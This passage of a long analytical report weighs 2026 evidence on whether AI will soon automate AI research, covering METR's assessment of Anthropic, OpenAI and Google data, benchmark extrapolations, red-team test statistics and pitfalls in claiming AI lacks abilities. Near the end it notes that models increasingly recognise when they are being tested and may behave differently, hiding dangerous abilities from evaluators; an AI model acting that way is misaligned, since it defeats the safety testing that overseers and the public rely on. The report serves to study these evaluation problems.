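Cotra's forecast seemed to err in the other direction. On January 14, 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after seeing the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that this was much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her January median and far below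 her revised guess. But her forecast was about the older tasks, and the newest models might have a longer horizon on those than on the new, harder ones. Testing them on the older tasks wouldn't settle the matter, because METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on those tasks unreliable.

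## Testing forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research

AI systems that could do month-long research projects could help build their successors, which might do the research even better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described it in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's members later expected slower progress, but in November 2026 they returned to 2027 in their forecasts. The main dispute about AI capabilities in late 2026 is whether the evidence supports those dates.

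### The forecast and the links it needs

The AI 2027 scenario included numerical predictions, so its writers could check them against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July, with more data, their estimate was closer to 75%.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given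 the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The forecast needs three links:

1. Models' test scores keep rising quickly.
2. The gains carry over to what AI researchers do all day, including deciding what to try next.
3. Faster research work produces better models sooner, instead of a longer queue for computing power.

The group first relied on METR's time horizons, but some of its dates depended as much on judgement as on measurement. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought full automation required from three years to one. At his assumed doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂3 ≈ 1.6 doublings).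 By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be long enough.

In November they used several methods, including these:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
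| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for Anthropic | February 2027 |

The four dates agree fairly well, but they aren't all independent of each other. Two of the methods use figures from Anthropic directly, and Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment of the company was the biggest single influence on their forecasts.

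### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the team was not unanimous.

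The evidence that readers can see comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range is safer to quote.

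A ratio of two rates also depends on the earlier rate. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 19 points a year since. The ratio is then 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points a year, the same recent progress gives a ratio of only 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

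METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates to get a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which is close to 2^0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall figure is 1.3, and 2.4 if it is 3. The difference matters a great deal to the forecast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November, whereas the group assumed 1.2 for May in one of its calculations.

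Estimates of staff productivity gains are much larger, but they measure something different. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt about even a fourfold gain, if that means AI helps as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour on the clock, including time spent in meetings and thinking.

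Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. The inference depends on how much research needs code. Suppose output grows with the amount of code raised to the power a, and everything else stays the same. Eight times the code then doubles output if a is 1/3 (8^(1/3) = 2), but raises it by only about 50% if a is 1/5. Kwa's calculation also assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If AI-written code is twice as long for the same job, the gain with a = 1/3 falls from 100% to 59%.

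METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. One researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A superhuman AI researcher would have to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. METR reported that AI could not yet do this, although staff saw "signs of life".

The assessment is therefore decent evidence that scores are rising faster and that AI is helping. It is weaker evidence for the other two links, because METR measured the pace of progress with the same sort of test scores that the forecast starts from. News reports left out some of these limits. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, omitting the qualifier "well-specified tasks". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot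 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) said METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, which credits AI with the entire speedup.

### What OpenAI and Google report from inside

OpenAI has published data on the second link, transfer to research work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The human direction matters, because over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

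A second post with the same main title followed on November 18. OpenAI reported that agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The results varied by task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

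This unevenness matters for the third link. Suppose agents instantly do the work that used to take 80% of a research project's hours, while people take as long as before to do the rest. The project then takes a fifth of the time, and improving the automated part further can't shorten it. OpenAI likewise warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

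According to the September post, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This would tend to exclude work that is hard to assess, so the success rates probably describe the part of research that is easier to check.

Other figures in the post are easy to overinterpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so a day an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as a day that produces a good one. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown.

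Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. This is consistent with METR's estimate, which was about Anthropic, but it is evidence against assuming that the same thing is happening at every AI company.

### Naam's ratios

Ramez Naam's comparison of extrapolated 80% horizons with the ones inside OpenAI and Google also covers the AI 2027 scenario:

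| Extrapolated horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| From the index scores of the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| From the original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| From the best index score on September 1 | 133 times | 177 times |

The last extrapolation is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. A 12-minute horizon can be consistent with agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A curve of the kind METR uses passes through both points if the 50% horizon is about two hours.

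Naam concludes that forecasters should stop relying on benchmarks now that they have data on real work. In an addendum he lists three replies to his critique, and OpenAI's data suggest a fourth.

**The index may be the wrong basis.** METR's own measurements support this objection. If the gap between 50% and 80% success is like that of earlier models, METR's November horizon of 27 hours at 50% success implies an 80% horizon of roughly 2 to 7 hours, far below the 26.7 hours that Naam's conversion gives for September. METR's new tasks are harder than its old ones, which may explain part of the difference. Using 2 to 7 hours cuts the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to between 10 and 35, which still leaves a large gap between tests and research work.

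**Anthropic may be far ahead.** If so, its internal horizon could be much longer than OpenAI's and Google's. This could help explain the bottom row of the table, which compares the best model anywhere with those two companies' internal results, but it can't explain the top row, where the models are the same on both sides. Only Anthropic has the data to test whether its lead helps explain the bottom row.

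**Some of the tasks may be impossible.** Researchers ask for things that can't be done, or that no one could do from the instructions given. If 15% of tasks at every length are like this, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't exceed 80%, so a comparison at that level is very sensitive to bad tasks. OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could check for them by having people attempt a sample of the tasks its agents failed.

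**Staff delegate harder tasks as models improve.** OpenAI found that its researchers increasingly handed over longer and higher-level work to agents. Suppose that in March, 80 of every 100 delegated tasks are routine and 20 are hard, and agents complete 50% of the routine tasks and 10% of the hard ones. By October they complete 70% of routine tasks and 25% of hard ones, but 60 of every 100 tasks are now hard. The overall completion rate rises only from 42% to 43%, although the agents have become much better at both kinds of task. Sorting tasks by length only partly solves this, since a vague three-hour task is harder than a clear one. OpenAI could find out how much the agents improved by giving March's tasks to October's models.

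The last two replies matter most for Naam's claim that slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon is widening the gap. But if the slope of the curve stayed the same, the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks means the horizon has doubled about 2.6 times since March, which is at least as fast as METR's trend. Agents may have improved quickly on long tasks while still failing a share of tasks at every length, which would hold the 80% figure down. Naam is right that the extrapolations overstate what agents reliably do at work, but his evidence that real progress is slow is much weaker.

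### Work that only people can judge

The forecast also depends on AI being able to choose research directions, where nobody can quickly check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but still did badly on some of them. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

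News reports differ on that last result, so any argument based on "none" needs to be checked against METR's own wording. Its strength also depends on how many evaluation designs METR staff judged. If they judged ten and found none useful, up to 26% of such designs could still be useful, at 95% confidence. If they judged 100, the limit is 3%. A comparison with designs by humans would also help, because experienced evaluators may reject most of one another's first ideas too.

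In a November essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. That argument is stronger for hospitals or courts than for AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, the typical researcher went from modest use of coding agents in January to more than $600 worth a day by mid-August.

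Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, interprets the same month's evidence very differently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts METR's estimate and says that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away. He stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But he also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how hard METR looked for them or what it would have counted as a bottleneck. METR's estimate was also for well-specified tasks, and scores on those tasks could fail to reveal a shortage of good research ideas for some time.

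Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. That could be true even if Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that the gap is growing. Suppose scores on easily verified tasks are 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years, and scores on hard-to-verify tasks follow one year behind, at 5, 10, 20 and 40. The gap grows from 5 points to 40, while the delay stays at one year.

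The delay is the more useful number for a forecast about 2027. A steady two-year delay in research judgement would push the arrival of a superhuman researcher well past 2027 unless faster progress shortened it, and a growing delay might postpone that arrival indefinitely. To measure the delay, evaluators would need to give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks and have the same judges mark the results without knowing which model produced them. METR's judgement tasks could serve this purpose if METR repeats them with new models. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as welcoming the tasks and saying that much more work is needed.

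### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and it would be a good reason if the evidence is as strong as METR's conclusions suggest. But without the evidence, readers can't judge whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusions, and METR writes that much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

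Access can also change during an investigation. Midway through this one, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

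The public and private versions of a company's claim can differ enough to matter. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

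Outside reviewers can find flaws in a company's evidence even when they agree with its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risks and accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Far less of the relevant evidence was public in November.

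Critics are at a disadvantage when companies keep results secret. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of unreleased models undercut that argument, but a sceptic had no way to include them. Critics have more to work with when a company publishes its figures. Naam's ratios cover OpenAI and Google because those companies released usable data, and he calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. Companies have a reason to disclose less if disclosure mostly brings criticism.

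OpenAI has called for a law requiring AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Some of the most useful figures would reveal few trade secrets. Examples are each new model's success rate on a fixed sample of last year's research tasks, and the share of those tasks that people also failed. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more direct proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators would then see the redacted evidence, but outside researchers could check it only if Congress made it public.

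## Checking whether the challenge itself goes too far

Critics who show that a company has too little evidence for an AI ability often go on to say that AI lacks that ability. They usually base this second claim on a few models' failures at a few tasks, and good evidence that AI lacks an ability is often harder to get than evidence of success.

### Why failures prove less than successes

The claim "no AI system can fix this bug" is false as soon as one system fixes it. No number of failures can prove it true, because a different system may succeed, or the same one may succeed with better instructions. One success does little to support a claim that a system is reliable, while 20 failures in a row count heavily against it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also says that passing a single test doesn't establish a capacity and that failing one doesn't rule it out.

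Failures can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 20 straight failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%. For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n. But repeating the same badly worded prompt 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent attempts.

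Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this calculation to safety tests, in which evaluators try to make a model produce harmful output. If 520 prompts produce none, the harm rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%, or one in 174. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, a test of that size would still find nothing 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't often produce harmful output on such prompts, but very weak evidence that it never does.

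### What makes a negative result strong

The tasks have to be solvable. Some river-crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* had no solution, so failing them showed nothing about the models. The ARC Prize Foundation took more care with ARC-AGI-2, its second set of grid puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and each task in the final set was solved by at least two people. This shows that each task is possible, but not that a typical person could solve them all.

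If the claim is about current AI, the models tested also have to be current, and testing one new model may not be enough. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a score of 97.46% on the ARC-AGI-3 games for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, dated October 13, 2026, and a score of 0.42% for Meta's Muse Spark Open, dated two days later. The two scores may come from different harnesses, but Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% even on the standard one. A researcher who ran a sound test on only Meta's brand-new model could have reported that AI can't play these games.

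Academic papers often draw conclusions about AI in general from tests of outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. For 12,668 of them, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the main model tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The tested model was a median of 10.45 points behind, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

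The 10.45-point figure may be too high, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the testing dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and had a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. But authors who report dates may also be more careful to test new models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the estimates. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many of the papers' conclusions testing a newer model would overturn.

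A negative result is also weak evidence if evaluators made little effort to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They can check their elicitation by trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose the procedure detects the ability in 90% of attempts when a model has it and gives a false alarm in 10% when a model doesn't. A negative result is then nine times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it, so it should lower an initial 50% estimate that the model has the ability to 10%. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, the same result would lower the estimate only to 40%. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability.

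Critics should also say in advance what result would change their minds. A critic who hasn't done so can dismiss every benchmark once a model solves it. Sometimes the dismissal will be right, since many benchmarks have faults, but it's more convincing from someone who named the fault while models were still failing the benchmark.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a person or animal knows, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

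Two examples from psychology show how this works. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but in experiments they stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since the researchers had removed the obvious obstacle, his failure was much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability.

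Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or adapt the task to each. In one experiment, image-recognition programs labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. No person would describe the patterns that way, but the programs could choose only from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from the same labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

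Some failures remained after such checks. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did not perform significantly above chance after a million. Firestone could find no superficial explanation and concluded that these networks lacked the ability. That conclusion was well supported, but it applied only to networks of that design.

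Both sides can misuse the distinction. If a company blames every failure on the prompt or the answer format, no result can count against its model. The company should instead name a change that would let the model succeed, then test it. For example, a model that can't answer a question in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one, which researchers can measure.

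Critics may excuse people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks the ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against this double standard in tests of grammar. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the underlying bias "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. The obvious remedy is to test people on the same items under the same conditions.

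The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that we shouldn't infer a machine's general competence from one success, as we would with a person. The same caution applies to failures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count objects in a picture. An adult who couldn't count would almost certainly fail the expert questions too, so a critic who interprets the counting errors as if a person had made them will underestimate the model.

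### Bowman on understating what models can do

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers trying to avoid hype had begun to make false claims about the limits of language models. He described several common mistakes:

- **Citing old failures as current ones.** In 2017, Jia and Liang altered a reading test in a way that cut a leading system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the altered test, but later papers still cited the original result as a weakness of current systems.
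- **Studying old models.** Bowman sampled ten papers that analysed language models at a 2021 conference, and the median delay between a model's release and the paper was nearly three years. Half of them studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.
- **Turning an argument about meaning into one about behaviour.** Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, in the sense of a connection between words and the world. Others cited this as if it showed that models would do badly at language tasks.
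- **Misreading tests that people built out of a model's mistakes.** If testers try 10,000 questions on a model that is right 99% of the time, and keep the 100 it gets wrong, the model will score 0% on the resulting test.

Bowman thought these mistakes could do practical harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing. The company may then ignore those researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Governments and researchers also can't prepare for powerful AI if they misjudge its progress.

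He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. He deliberately didn't ask for this in reports of success, because developers usually carry successes over to the next model and try to fix failures. Many abilities do carry over, but a success can also disappear when the harness or the users change, as the medical trial with members of the public showed. Reports of success therefore need those details too.

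Falsely denying that AI can do something doesn't correct hype, and readers who discover the error may stop trusting the critic altogether. This is true even if, as others reply, hype does more damage because companies have far more money and publicity than their critics. Bowman agreed that hype was real and harmful, and probably worst in company announcements and the media.

The wish to avoid hype probably doesn't explain most underclaiming. Researchers who present a new method have a reason to make existing ones look bad. One paper on Bowman's list used Bender and Koller's argument to motivate a new training technique, even though it still trained models only on text. If this motive is common, appeals for balance won't help much, and journals would do better to require comparisons with the best existing models. The lag that Gringras and Salahshoor measured suggests that five years of warnings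 haven't solved the problem.

### Forecasts that were too low

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems on which the best models scored about 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest ones to "resist AIs for several years at least". A month later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25% of the problems. That didn't refute Tao, because o3 may have solved mostly the easier ones. But in October 2026, less than two years after his remark, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which no person had proved. His estimate now looks too cautious, although success on one open conjecture doesn't show that models could solve every problem in the set.

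Models have also improved quickly on the ARC-AGI tests. ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on March 24, 2025. By December, the best commercial model had scored 37.6% and the best entry in the public competition had scored 24% (ARC Prize, 2025). The top score in November 2026 was 95.8%.

AI models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched on March 25, 2026, people could solve all of its games, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on the adapted harness, and ARC Prize noted that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the same harness in November, less than eight months after the launch. A very low score on a new test is therefore a poor reason to expect models to keep failing it for years.

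Ajeya Cotra of METR has explained how she came to make a forecast she soon considered too low. In January 2026, the longest time horizon was about five hours. Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 hours by December, and raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. If she had used the pace of 2025 alone, one doubling every 3.5 months, she would have got

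5 × 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 54 hours.

She concluded that the most recent year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. METR's later measurements leave it unclear whether her original forecast or her correction was more accurate.

### Forecasts that were too high

Other forecasts were too optimistic. Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The company's first paid service began in 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

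Hinton forecast that software would read scans better than people and that hospitals would then need no new radiologists. Even where the first claim is true, the second doesn't follow, because radiologists also advise other doctors, decide which scans to take and perform procedures.

In these examples, people underestimated AI on tests and mathematical problems, and mostly overestimated how soon it would take over a job or operate safely in the physical world. The pattern is plausible, because a test has a clear answer and doesn't require anyone to change how a hospital or a road works. But people remember forecasts that were badly wrong, so these famous cases can't show whether forecasters in general tend to overestimate or underestimate AI.

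### An argument from principle

Some critics don't rely on failures at all. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their reasoning has four main steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Such systems are "non-ergodic", meaning roughly that averages don't reveal how a single course of events will go.
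3. Machine learning guarantees good results only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and a non-ergodic system keeps producing cases that don't.
4. No computer can therefore have an adequate model of human intelligence, or reproduce it.

They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across outcomes grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original money, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly all their money, even though the average keeps rising.

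The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A model with no guarantee of working on new cases may still succeed on them. People have no guarantee either, yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to new situations without preparation. They don't show that a machine would have to model the whole human system to do the same. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without modelling the grandmaster's brain. They could answer that chess is a closed game and life isn't, but then they would need to show how open a task has to be before machines must fail.

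Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against the argument that general AI must be achievable because the brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. They reply that simulating a brain exactly would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason not to assume that physics guarantees we can build general AI, though engineers may not need to copy a brain to build it.

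The other half of their paper criticises benchmarks for contamination, faulty tests and selective reporting. Much of this is correct, and they acknowledge that it doesn't prove their thesis. A bad test doesn't show whether a model has the ability. But some of their evidence was out of date. They cite scores of roughly 23% from SWE-Bench Pro's release, but months before they wrote, the best score on its public tasks had already more than tripled. They also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* as if it made the limits of reasoning models obvious, without mentioning the disputes about it.

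Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests with hidden, continually renewed material will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 come close to such a test. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on them a month before the date on the paper, but the paper doesn't mention them. Nine days after that date, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, and the proof can't have been in their training data because nobody had written one before.

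Landgrebe and Smith could reply that games and mathematics aren't open-ended because they have fixed rules. They would then have to describe a test that is open-ended. They claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and no number of failures could prove that, so readers need to know what success would disprove it.

### Who has to prove what

How much evidence a claim needs depends on the decision someone has to make. Suppose a buyer would gain $3,000 from a model that has some ability and lose $1,000 on one that doesn't. Buying makes sense if the chance that the model has the ability is above 25%. Now suppose a safety assessor is checking a model for a dangerous ability, and releasing a model that has it would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Release makes sense only if the chance is below about 1%. If both put the chance at 10%, the buyer should not buy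 and the assessor should not approve release without safeguards.

Even if the buyer and the assessor agree completely about the evidence, the buyer needs evidence that the model has an ability, while the assessor needs evidence that it lacks one. A critic who tells the assessor that nobody has proved the model dangerous is wrongly applying the buyer's rule to the assessor's decision.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Several companies faced a similar dilemma in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards. The laboratory trial with 153 novices later found no clear benefit from AI, but its results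 were too imprecise to rule one out.

Testing has also become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently during a test could fail to show a dangerous ability, even if the same test detected that ability in the positive control. Still, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove a hidden ability exists. It also distinguishes ability from propensity, since a system that can do something harmful won't necessarily attempt it. An assessor can reasonably require safeguards because of a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, but shouldn't tell the public that it does.

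Kaur's calculations show how much testing a proof of absence can require. A regulator who starts at even odds that a model is safe, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, needs evidence that favours safety by 100 to 1. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at that standard takes 915 independent prompts, all without a harmful answer. Distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes about 92,000. For very rare dangers, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks.

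### Bets, recorded forecasts and joint tests

A bet forces both sides to say exactly what they disagree about. At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, will need judges, so even with a careful bet the two sides can disagree about who won.

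The stakes of a bet can also show how confident a critic is. A critic who puts the chance of some AI achievement at less than 10% should expect to profit from betting $900 against $100 that it won't happen. Accepting that bet gives readers a number to hold the critic to. Refusing it doesn't prove the critic is insincere, since people have other reasons not to gamble.

Recorded forecasts do the same without money. A common way to score them is

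(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. The average over many forecasts is a much better guide to a person's judgement than one famous mistake. Cotra's experience suggests another precaution. She named a measure, a date and a range, but by the end of the year METR could no longer measure the longest horizons reliably on the original tasks. A forecast should also state what happens if the measure stops working.

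The most direct way to settle a dispute is for both sides to design the test together. ARC Prize and OpenAI came close to this with ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet told The Decoder that there had been "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI about how best to test its models. But the public dispute about the harness came after a low score, when each side already knew which settings favoured it. Publishing the agreed settings before the first run would have given them less reason to suspect each other.

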